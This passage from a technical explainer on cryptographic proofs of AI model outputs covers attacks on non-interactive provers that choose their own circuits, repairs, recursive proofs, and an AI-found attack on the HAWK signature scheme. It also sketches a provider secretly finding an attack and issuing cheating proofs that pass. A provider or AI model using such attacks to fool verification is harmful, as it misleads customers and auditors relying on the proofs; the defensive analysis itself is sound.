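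The attack does not affect the interactive GKR protocol, in which the verifier picks the challenges. It applies to provers that can choose the circuit, so one repair is to have someone else choose it in advance. Another is to use a hash function that the circuit cannot compute, for example because the hash needs more sequential steps than the circuit has levels.

For a neural network, it therefore matters whether the weights are constants or input. A provider that chooses the weights also chooses the circuit if the weights are constants in it. Treating them as input is safer because a registrar can then fix the circuit for everyone, but the provider's choice of weights still has a lot of influence over what the architecture computes. The 2025 attack used specially designed circuits, not a standard transformer, so it is a reason for caution but not a known way to cheat in the systems in the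 table.

The repair that relies on a harder hash function conflicts with a common way to shorten proofs. In a recursive proof, the prover runs the verifier on a longer proof and proves that the verifier accepted. The verifier computes hashes, so the circuit has to compute them too. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs this way and has already built a circuit for BLAKE3, the function that produces Sable's challenges. A system that uses recursive proofs therefore has to rely on a circuit that the prover cannot choose.

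Other protocols avoid the transform. Das and colleagues present a two-message argument that uses private information retrieval. They prove that if the retrieval scheme is secure, the argument is sound against non-uniform provers of size up to 2<sup>κ</sup>, where κ is the security level. A customer who is online can also send random challenges directly to the provider. The proof then convinces only that customer, because nobody else can tell whether the challenges were random.

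### AI that finds cryptographic attacks

Computational soundness depends on certain problems being too hard for anyone to solve in time, and AI systems have started to solve some problems that were thought to be that hard. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of its keys, and the model found it in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

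HAWK is a signature scheme, not a commitment scheme, and relies on a different lattice problem from SIS, so the attack does not break any of the commitments discussed here. But it weakens a common reason for trusting a newer scheme, which is that experts have studied it for a few years without finding a serious flaw.

A similar loss would break many commitments. If the best attack takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps, a machine that performs a trillion steps per second needs about 10<sup>19</sup> years. If the exponent is halved, the attack takes 2<sup>64</sup> steps, which the same machine can perform in about seven months and a provider with a thousand such machines can perform in a few hours.

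The customer may not hear about an attack in time. Leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and the provider whose outputs need checking may be one of them. If the provider found an attack privately, outsiders would see only proofs that pass.

The danger also depends on how long the proof has to be reliable. A customer who checks a proof today is safe from attacks discovered next year, because a cheating provider would have needed the attack today. An auditor who opens a stored proof next year needs evidence that it predates the attack. A commitment to the weights has to remain secure for as long as the provider uses it. Replacing it takes another trusted pass over the weights, which took FlashProve 2,324 seconds for its 401-billion-weight model.

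Machine-checked proofs rule out mistakes in the mathematical argument. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers proved their protocol's soundness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result still depends on the cryptographic assumptions, and the developers tested the actual programs but did not prove them correct.

Designers can reduce the number of assumptions. Solberg kept BLAKE3 for the planned recursive proofs because a hash function designed for such proofs would add another assumption, even though it would require several times less computation. A registrar could also publish two commitments to the same weights, one based on a hash function and one on SIS, and require the provider to open both at every point. To report a false value, the provider would then have to break both schemes. This would require a second pass over the weights at registration and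 a second set of openings in every proof. Longer texts and larger batches would again spread the work of these openings over more tokens.
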